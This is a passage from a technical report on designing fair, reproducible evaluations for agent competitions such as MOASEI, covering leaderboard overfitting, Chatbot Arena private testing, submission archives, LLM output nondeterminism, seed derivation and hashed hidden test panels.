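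Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a set step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 1 point, five submissions might produce the following:

| Submission | Score on the hidden seeds | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 30 |
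| 3 | 31.4 | 31 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 31 |
| 5 | 32.6 | 33 |

The team never learns that its second version did slightly better than its first, so it can't build on a gain that may be luck. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, as it does in the random-guessing attack. Another version of the Ladder, which needs no preset step, compares a new entry with the team's previous best on each test case and shows the new score if the gain exceeds one standard error of the paired difference.

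Blum and Hardt reran this second version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten could have been due to chance. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the random-guessing attack, where its scores stayed close to the true ones.

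A team can weaken the protection by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that applies the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, so extra accounts give no advantage.

These methods are most useful when test data are scarce. A simulator can produce new seeds with no extra work, so organisers can run a live leaderboard on one set and rank the final entries on another. Hand-written configurations take more work to replace, and a Ladder would let organisers reuse them for longer.

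### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests provide a natural test of how much adaptive overfitting happens in practice. Kaggle usually splits each hidden test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the contest, but they see their private scores, which determine the winner, only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

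In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the private scores closely followed the public ones. The exception did not have a properly random split. The top tenth of submissions showed slight signs of overfitting. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, for example, this group's public scores were about one percentage point too high. In many contests, public and private scores differed by more than chance would explain, although most of the differences were too small to matter.

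Five contests had larger average gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues attribute to very small test sets or non-random splits. One contest used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective sample was much smaller than 4,000. MOASEI has the same weakness because its 213 episodes come from only six configurations. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, more than any panel of hand-written configurations will contain.

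They conclude that a change in the kind of data may be a more serious problem than reusing the test set, and they question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. This is a fair reading of contests with large test sets, but it gives little reassurance about reusing a small set of configurations.

Blum and Hardt offer a possible explanation for the lack of overfitting. If people use the test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats their best one, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Still, selection does sometimes lead to worse choices. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings of a learning program. In about 40% of them, the search at least once replaced a choice with one that looked better in validation but did worse on new data. Neural networks were among the methods most affected.

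### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that rates language models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and then chose which to release. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the site, as the paper discloses.

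To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The 95% intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

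Their simulation of the advantage is less convincing. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions are assumed to vary. It reports a separate simulation in which 50 identical versions received almost the same rating. This is expected if each version received many votes, because the ratings of identical models converge as votes accumulate. The gap between the two real copies shows that their ratings were still far from converged after the votes they had received.

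LMArena's operators first replied that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that this doesn't answer the criticism, since the company can use the private scores to decide which model to release. The operators argue in a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that new votes quickly remove the selection bias. They promised that if more than 10 versions of a model had been tested in parallel, they would label its score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after release. According to Arena, the operators' newer site, all companies may test several versions.

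New votes help, but how much depends on whether the old ones still count. If a model has 2,000 votes when its company selects it and receives 2,000 more after release, a rating that weights all 4,000 equally still contains half of the original luck, while a rating based only on the new votes contains none of it.

The Kaggle and Arena findings are compatible. Kaggle picks winners using data that gave entrants no feedback, so a team gains nothing by overfitting the public scores. On Chatbot Arena, the votes that helped a company choose a model could also count towards its published rating. The studies also measure different things. Roelofs and colleagues measured score gaps and deliberately left out changes in rank. When many entries have similar scores, a small error can change their order, as it did for the two identical copies.

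Kaggle's private scores also can't show whether a model has specialised in the contest's kind of data, because the public and private parts of the test set usually come from the same source. Singh and colleagues tested this by training models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

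### An archive of negotiating agents

A submission archive is a public store of past entries that other people can run. Researchers can use it to test old entries on configurations created after those entries were submitted, so the entrants can't have fitted their policies to these configurations.

The Supply Chain Management League, part of the long-running ANAC competition for negotiating agents, has a public archive of submissions. In the league, agents run simulated factories and negotiate to buy and sell goods. ANAC announced the 2025 winners on 21 August and by 26 August had published the code and reports of all that year's agents, alongside those of earlier years. Anyone can install the collection as a Python package.

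The 2025 results include the previous year's winners for comparison:

| Track | 2024 winner | Best 2025 winner |
|---|---|---|
| OneShot | 1.0915 | 1.0896 |
| Standard | 0.9922 | 1.0088 |

In the 2025 OneShot track, the 2024 winner scored slightly higher than all three agents that shared first place. Its 2024 score may have been partly luck, but its 2025 score came from new simulations, which suggests that the agent was strong. The result also suggests that OneShot agents improved little in a year, while the new winner of the Standard track did better than the old one. Both 2024 winners are listed as 2025 participants, so their teams may have changed the code between the two events.

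ANAC also runs repeated tournaments with much the same group of agents. Its *Tournament 19203 Results* lists several, each with 5 to 10 configurations. In one, with 1,900 simulations, the agent Rchan beat LatticeOneshotAgent by 10 points out of about 10,500. LatticeOneshotAgent led by 95 points in another with 3,800 simulations, which apparently include the first 1,900. If those two are counted as one, there are seven separate tournaments with full results, and LatticeOneshotAgent won all of them. BayesianAgent finished anywhere from third to tenth, so a single tournament would have been poor evidence of its usual rank.

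The repeats also help rank Rchan and AlmostEqualAgent, which shared first place in the 2025 OneShot final. Agents with those names appear in all seven tournaments, and Rchan finished ahead every time. If the two were equally good and the tournaments independent, the chance of the same agent finishing ahead all seven times would be about 1.6%. Rchan therefore seems to be the stronger agent against these opponents, unless its team improved it after the final.

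### What MOASEI could do with its old entries

MOASEI's organisers have most of what they need for an archive, because the 2025 rules required entrants to submit source code, training code and trained weights. The simulators, practice configurations and evaluation scripts are already public. In 2025, Patino and colleagues announced a plan to release past submissions, but their 2026 report doesn't list submissions among its future releases. For the 2026 event, the host conference, AAMAS, asked organisers for a plan to share results, such as open access to entrants' code. Its *Competition Proposals* also made commitment to open access one of the selection criteria.

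Anyone with the old wildfire entries could run them on new configurations and check whether the University of Tehran and Markov Mayhem still only match the smallest-fire rule. This would largely settle the doubt about whether the 2025 test configurations had been public. The test would be useful even if both teams had trained on the 2025 configurations, because neither could have trained on the new ones.

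An archive would also make it possible to measure progress between years. The made-up scores below come from two rounds, the second with harder configurations:

| Policy | First-round configurations | Second-round configurations |
|---|---|---|
| First-round winner | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Second-round winner | 12.1 | 9.0 |

Running both policies on both sets shows that the second winner is better on each, even though the published winning scores would fall from 11.4 to 9.0. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older policy, since its team never saw the second round's practice files and the newer team may have trained on the first round's test. A third set, drawn from conditions that both teams prepared for, would be fairer.

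Organisers could also use the archive to correct scoring errors. They could replay BIT Student's crashed runs, find the step where the policy failed, and award the partial score due under the rules. If they published the score of every episode, other researchers could replace the incorrectly combined standard errors with a paired comparison.

Old entries could also act as unfamiliar teammates or opponents. In the wildfire track, a firefighter returning from a refill could follow Markov Mayhem's policy while the rest of the team followed the new entrant's. For the 2026 ride-sharing track, the organisers planned for entries to compete for the same passengers, but only one team, DLC, entered. An archive could not have supplied opponents that year because nobody had entered the track in 2025. DLC's policy could be the first archived opponent in a future round.

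### The costs of publishing entries

With a public archive, a team could download last year's winner, change one setting and submit it. A leaderboard full of such near-copies would be little help in judging which methods work. But fields also improve by building on earlier work. Organisers can ask entrants to name any archived code they used, then run the original and the new entry on new configurations. They can judge the new entry by its lead over the original, which shows what the change contributed.

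Entrants can also tune their policies against archived ones. If the test always uses Markov Mayhem's policy as a teammate, an entrant can train with it thousands of times and learn its behaviour without learning to work with unfamiliar teammates. Organisers could reserve some of each year's entries as partners for the next test and publish them afterwards. This would delay their release by a year, and it works only when enough teams enter. MOASEI had five entries in two years across three tracks, so its organisers would also have to write some partner policies themselves.

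Old software stops working as the programs it depends on change. Entries that rely on a company's online model are especially fragile, because the company can withdraw it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing in comparisons. They argue that removing models can make the remaining ratings unreliable, since the site uses chains of comparisons to rank models that are never compared directly. A competition archive has a similar problem if only the entries that are easiest to maintain still work, because progress against those may not reflect progress against the best entries.

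### Releasing or hiding the test

The organisers must also decide what to do with the seeds and configurations after each round.

| | Release after the round | Keep hidden and reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check the scores | Anyone | Only the organisers and people they trust |
| Comparing different years | Rerun old entries on the new test | Compare scores on the same test |
| Main risk | Later entrants train on the released test | Entrants learn from published scores, or the test leaks |
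| Work for the next round | New seeds and configurations | Little |

Releasing seeds is clearly better than withholding them, because new ones are trivial to generate and entrants can use the old ones to replay their episodes and find mistakes. The organisers should release seeds only after the ranking is final and never use them to rank entries again.

Configurations take more work to prepare, so organisers are tempted to reuse them. With a working archive of submissions, organisers can compare years by running old entries on new configurations. They then have less reason to keep the old configurations hidden, which is usually done to preserve a fixed test for such comparisons. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could not have resolved the confusion over MOASEI's 2025 configurations from the scores alone.

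Entrants can specialise even when the test is hidden. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines evaluators that hide some or all of their methods, warns that models may overfit the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, although users keep writing new questions. Likewise, entrants who see the same style of wildfire map every year may prepare for that style without knowing the exact maps.

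If organisers can't write a full set of new configurations every year, they can reuse some hidden ones and add a few new ones as a check. Suppose this year's entries beat the smallest-fire rule by an average of 6 points on the reused configurations and 2 points on the new ones. The rule can't have adapted to the reused configurations, so the difference may mean that the entrants have adapted to them. With only a few new configurations, the difference could also be chance, or the new ones may suit the rule better. It would help to run entries from before the hidden test was first used. If those older entries beat the rule by the same amount on both sets, the newer entries have probably adapted to the reused configurations, and the organisers should retire and publish those configurations.

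## Designing an evaluation pipeline that others can rerun

An archived policy is much more useful if it still earns the score the organisers published. Rerunning an evaluation can mean running the same code on the same seeds and expecting identical numbers, running the same code on new seeds and expecting the same conclusion, or writing new code from the published description and expecting the same conclusion.

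In the 2025 wildfire track, an exact rerun would give the University of Tehran 5.27 on WS1 again. With new seeds the average would change a little, but Tehran should still do about as well as the smallest-fire rule. An independent replication would require rebuilding the simulator or training a similar network with other software. An exact rerun is good for finding clerical mistakes, such as a score copied from the wrong file, but it can't show whether a result was lucky because it uses the same seeds.

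*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) uses "replicability" for an exact repeat and "reproducibility" for getting the same qualitative result despite minor differences. Some researchers swap the two terms, so it is safer to say what was rerun and what matched.

### Exact repeats of training

Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to play the Atari game Breakout. They gave each source of randomness its own seeded random number generator and turned on deterministic arithmetic on the GPU. They then let one source vary at a time and trained five networks for each case.

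| What varied between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0.0 |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 |
| Which past experiences the network learned from | 132.8 | 8.9 |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 |

GPU rounding differences alone spread the scores by about 12% of their average. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the order of the other sources of variation is uncertain. All five identical runs in the first row scored 146.7, well above the average of every other group, so the fixed seeds may have been a lucky combination. Rerunning them would produce 146.7 every time without showing what the method usually achieves.

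The same deterministic program gave different learning curves on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Getting identical numbers may therefore require running the same code on the same machine.

Reveron-Fonseca had an easier case, training small networks on one laptop processor. Six runs in the red-ball grid world repeated earlier pilot runs, and all six final networks matched the originals bit for bit. The repeat runs also saved extra copies of the networks along the way, so the match confirmed that saving them didn't disturb training. The match doesn't show that another computer would produce the same networks.

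### Independent implementations

Like the three versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah, different versions of other algorithms can produce very different results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested five public versions of PPO, a popular training algorithm, on 56 games. Three versions beat human players in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. When the researchers repeated an earlier study with a different version of another algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed.

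Small choices in the code can cause such differences. In a pilot with a third algorithm, one library started reducing random exploration at the first frame, while another did so only much later. Disagreement between two versions doesn't show which one is wrong.

Agents built around language models have the same problem. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) built the same agent designs in three software frameworks and kept each framework's default prompts and error handling. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores on one set of travel tasks were 90.4, 68.3 and 59.5. Some of that gap may be noise between runs, and Emde and colleagues advise against reading too much into single pairs. Across all their tests, though, changing the framework mattered about as much as changing the model.

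Independent implementations are necessary when someone claims that an entry won because of its training method, such as a graph network, but not for ranking finished policies in a competition.

### Why a language model's answers change under load

A team could enter a policy that queries a language model for each action. The model's answers can vary between runs, as the coding agents' answers did, even with greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable word.

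The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how differences in word probabilities between runs can change a model's answer. At one point in an answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 0.01 percentage points, so the first run chose "know" and the second chose "have".

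One study ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For one small reasoning model using BF16, a 16-bit number format, accuracy on a 30-question mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, or almost three questions. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. On a set of 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1 point. These models are now old, and newer ones may vary by different amounts, but their arithmetic still involves rounding.

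On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. Willison (2025) quotes Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post listed on *Connectionism*, the research page of the AI company Thinking Machines. The post names this changing load as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with SGLang, a program for serving language models. Varying only the load changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

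The model-serving programs SGLang and vLLM both offer modes meant to make output repeatable. In tests by Xin and colleagues, these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs repeatable output can cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%.

The modes don't always work, either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same prompt and random state always produce exactly the same scores for every possible next word. They tested the two modes in four set-ups. With one model, three set-ups passed every comparison, but in the fourth, only 3 of 384 comparisons matched when the system processed the same text in one block instead of word by word. With a second model, all four set-ups failed some comparisons of every kind. This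 test is stricter than a competition needs, because a mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the chosen word. According to *DiFR* (2025), such modes give identical results only while the model, software and device stay the same.

Organisers who run the model on their own machine can avoid most of this by sending requests one at a time. They should still run a few hundred requests twice and compare the answers.

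### Model providers that accept a seed

A seed fixes the random choice of words when a model isn't using greedy decoding. *Seeding for Reproducibility*, a guide to Emde and colleagues' MASEval library, lists which providers accept a seed. OpenAI and Google do, as does Hugging Face's software for running models locally. Anthropic doesn't, and MASEval stops with an error if a user sets one for an Anthropic model.

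A model that accepts a seed may still give different answers to the same request. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the seed as a "best effort" that does not guarantee the same output. Microsoft's *reproducible output* gives the same warning for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, and adds that longer answers tend to vary more. According to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, answers will "mostly" be identical if the seed, the request and a code called the system fingerprint all match. The fingerprint changes when OpenAI alters its servers, which may happen a few times a year. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has since marked the seed as deprecated in one of its interfaces.

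*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may also replace a model without changing its name. Organisers who allow hosted models should therefore save every prompt and response with its date. Others can then check how the responses led to the score, even if the model is no longer available.

### Time limits and hardware

MOASEI's 2025 rules limited the time for each decision, so the scores depend on the speed of the organisers' computer. Suppose a ride-sharing planner keeps improving its routes until one second has passed. On a computer twice as fast, it can compare twice as many routes, so the same code with the same seed may score higher. On a slow computer, another entry may miss the time limit.

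Speed also varies on a single machine. Krishnamachari lists overheating, background programs and automatic changes in processor speed among the causes, and recommends shuffling the order of runs. Without shuffling, the slow periods might all fall on one entry.

Limiting how many routes the planner compares, instead of how many seconds it runs, would make its choices the same on any machine. But a neural network doesn't compare routes, so there is no fair common unit for all entries. As a compromise, organisers can ask entrants to cap their own searches by count, and set a generous time limit that stops only programs that are stuck. If organisers record how long every decision took and none came near the limit, the limit probably had little effect on the ranking.

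Evaluators should also save every action. Anyone can then feed the actions back into the simulator with the same seed and check the score, without running the policy or owning similar hardware. Evaluators must also record the type of processor that ran the simulator, because PyTorch, which free-range-zoo is built on, can produce different random numbers on a GPU and a CPU from the same seed.

### Deriving seeds from names

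A large evaluation needs thousands of seeds. MASEval calculates them all from one global seed. For each component of each run, it combines four pieces of information and puts them through a hash function $h$:

$$\text{seed} = h(\text{global seed},\ \text{task},\ \text{repetition},\ \text{component}).$$

A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. MASEval uses a standard one called SHA-256 and converts the result into a whole number that a random number generator accepts. Its guide gives these examples for repetition 0 of a task called task_1:

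| Global seed | Component | Derived seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | agent | 778051139 |
| 0 | environment | 1348051591 |
| 1 | agent | 1297896250 |
| 1 | environment | 886012105 |

A seed depends only on its own label, so adding a component later leaves all the others unchanged.

By default, all components vary between repetitions. To keep a component such as a control agent the same, the user can leave the repetition number out of the hash with the per_repetition setting. MASEval logs every derived seed with the results.

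In a wildfire competition, the label for the simulator's seed should include the configuration and the repetition but not the entry's name, so that every policy faces the same chance events, as a paired comparison requires. A policy that makes its own random choices should get a separate seed, with the entry's name in the label.

The label can also keep training, validation and test seeds apart. ARLBench, a benchmark for tuning training methods automatically, recommends different seeds for each in its *Considerations for Seeding*. It trains with the seed the user supplies, validates with the next number up, and uses 100, 101 and so on for the final test. But it also recommends training on at least ten seeds, 0 to 9, so run 0 validates on seed 1, which is also the training seed of run 1. This probably does little harm, because no policy is validated on its own training seed, but including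 "training", "validation" or "test" in a hashed label would avoid the overlap.

Two labels can produce the same seed by chance. With about two billion possible seeds, an evaluation that uses 1,536 has roughly a 1 in 1,800 chance of at least one duplicate. A program can quickly check the log for duplicates.

### Fixing the claim, then running a pilot

The organisers should first write down what the competition is meant to establish and how they will rank entries. A usable claim might be that the winner scores higher on average than the smallest-fire rule on configurations from a stated generator. They should also decide when entries share first place, for example when the 95% interval for an entry's paired difference from the top scorer includes zero.

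The plan should also state how large a difference must be to matter. Before testing whether memory helped in the red-ball grid world, Reveron-Fonseca required a lead of at least 15 percentage points over a network of the same size that knew the time. The actual lead of 3.3 points was statistically significant but fell short of that threshold, so the study reports the hypothesis as unsupported. Without the threshold, it would have been easy to present the same result as a success.

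Reveron-Fonseca's program stored a hash of the plan and would not continue a series of runs if the plan had changed. The plan was not on a public registry, so outsiders have to trust the study's record of when the rules were set. Organisers can avoid this doubt by publishing their plans.

The next step is a pilot to estimate the variances, which needs only the baseline policies. The pilot can also test the simulator. Krishnamachari recommends checks with known answers. With lightning and spreading switched off, no new fires should appear, and at the end of any episode, every fire that existed must either have gone out, have burned out or still be burning. The organisers can release the pilot configurations for practice afterwards, but shouldn't reuse them in the final test.

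### Publishing a hash of the hidden panel

The organisers should publish the generator, a program that turns a seed and the announced ranges into configuration files, and run it with a secret seed to draw the held-out panel. They should publish the panel's SHA-256 hash before the deadline so that they can later prove they didn't alter the panel. Changing even one fire in one configuration would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

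The hash must not reveal the hidden panel. If each hidden configuration combines four settings with four possible values each, there are only 256 possibilities, and an entrant could hash them all in less than a second. An entrant could also find a small secret seed by trying every value up to a million in the published generator. The organisers should choose a very long random seed and add a long random string to the panel before hashing it. They release both after scoring so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

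A matching hash proves that the panel didn't change after the hash was published. An organiser could still have generated a hundred panels and published the hash of the one that best suited a friend's entry, and the panel could still leak.

A stricter method is to take the seed from a public event after the deadline, such as a named lottery draw. Nobody knows the panel before then, so nobody can leak it or choose it. In advance, the organisers publish the generator and its hash and announce which draw they will use. But they can't inspect the panel before entries close, so the generator has to reject unusable configurations by a published rule.

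Either way, organisers should open the panel only once. The program that controlled access to Reveron-Fonseca's 64 sealed maps recorded a hash of the analysis when it opened them, and would not open them again for a different analysis. The study later ran two additional networks on the same maps under a separate record, and the paper labels those results exploratory. Organisers who find a fault after scoring and have to rerun the panel should likewise publish both sets of results.

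### From test run to final scores

Before the final scoring, each entry needs a test run on configurations outside the panel. According to free-range-zoo's *Basic Usage*, an agent must have one function that receives observations and another that returns an action for every parallel episode. Some simulators expect 16-bit integers and others 32-bit integers, so an entry that works in one track can fail in another. The test should include extreme cases, such as a start with no firefighters or with the largest permitted number of fires. Such a test might have revealed BIT Student's crash on WS3. Teams should get the error messages and a few days for repairs, but no scores.

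The organisers then freeze each entry in a container, a package that holds the program, its libraries and most of its operating system. They send the team a hash of the container so both sides can later confirm which version ran. The container doesn't include the processor or all the software that controls a GPU, so the organisers must record those separately. They should also cut off internet access unless the rules allow a hosted model.

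Every entry and baseline runs on the same panel, with the same seeds, on the same kind of machine. The wildfire example in free-range-zoo's *Quickstart* resets the simulator without passing a seed, so a scoring script based on it needs to add one. The example also loads configurations from Python pickle files, which can become unreadable when the package that created them changes, and opening one from a stranger can run harmful code. Plain text files are safer to archive. Running 1% of the episodes twice and checking that the scores match exactly takes little compute and helps find randomness that the seeds don't control.

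Organisers should announce beforehand how they will handle crashes and missed deadlines. Krishnamachari warns against quietly dropping failed runs, because "Crashes are often results". In the wildfire track, a late decision could count as "wait" for that step, and after a crash the simulator could continue with the firefighters idle. If a power cut interrupts a run, the organisers should repeat it with the same seed, because the entry didn't cause the failure. Reveron-Fonseca's program stopped at every failure until someone restarted it by hand. It stopped twice, once for a planned restart of the machine and once when memory ran low, and the study kept the partial results of both runs.

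The organisers should keep the score of every episode, along with its configuration, seed, crashes and late decisions. Seven policies with 1,536 episodes each produce 10,752 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. From these rows they can calculate an interval for each policy on each configuration, so readers can see where an entry did badly. If the overall ranking is meant to apply to new configurations, they have to calculate its interval with configurations, rather than episodes, as the independent observations.

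### An example manifest

A manifest is a short file that states exactly what ran. MASEval automatically saves the settings, the version of the code, the installed packages and details of the computer with every result. Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the versions of both the tested program and the test, and to the environment they ran in. A manifest for a wildfire track might look like this, with made-up values and shortened hashes:

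```yaml
claim: higher average reward than smallest-fire on new configurations
ranking: average reward over configurations
shared_first_place: paired 95% interval against top entry includes 0
simulator: free-range-zoo, code version 4e1a
simulator_device: cpu
generator: make_panel.py, sha256 7c90
panel: 48 configurations, sha256 b31f, published 1 March
episodes_per_configuration: 32
simulator_seed: hash of global seed, test, configuration, repetition
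global_seed: released after scoring
decision_limit: 5 seconds, then wait
crash_rule: idle until the episode ends
entries:
  team_a: container sha256 02dd
  smallest_fire: container sha256 e8a4
analysis: rank.py, sha256 55b7
machine: processor, memory and operating system
```

Organizers can publish most of these lines before the deadline. They add the container hashes when entries close, and release the global seed and the panel itself after scoring.

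### Opening everything after scoring

With a published hash, the panel can stay hidden from entrants during the round and everyone can still examine it afterwards. The next round then needs a new panel drawn from the generator.

After scoring, the organisers should release the panel, seeds, containers, recorded actions, episode scores and analysis program. Each allows a different check:

| Check | What an outsider needs | What it can find |
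|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the results | Episode scores and analysis program | Wrong totals or error bars |
| Replay the actions | Simulator, panel, seeds and recorded actions | Wrong episode scores |
| Run the policies again | Containers and similar hardware | A mistaken version of an entry, or effects of the time limit |
| Use new seeds on the same panel | Containers and simulator | A ranking that depended on lucky episodes |
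| Draw a new panel | Containers and generator | A ranking that depended on the chosen configurations |

Recalculating scores from recorded actions takes minutes, while running every policy again may take days. If a team refuses to publish its code, the organisers can still release the recorded actions. Outsiders can then check the scores but cannot test the policy on anything new.

Before a winner is announced, someone outside the organising team should test the release by using the manifest to rerun one configuration on another computer and comparing the scores episode by episode. A missing file or an unrecorded setting is much easier to fix while the original machine is still running.
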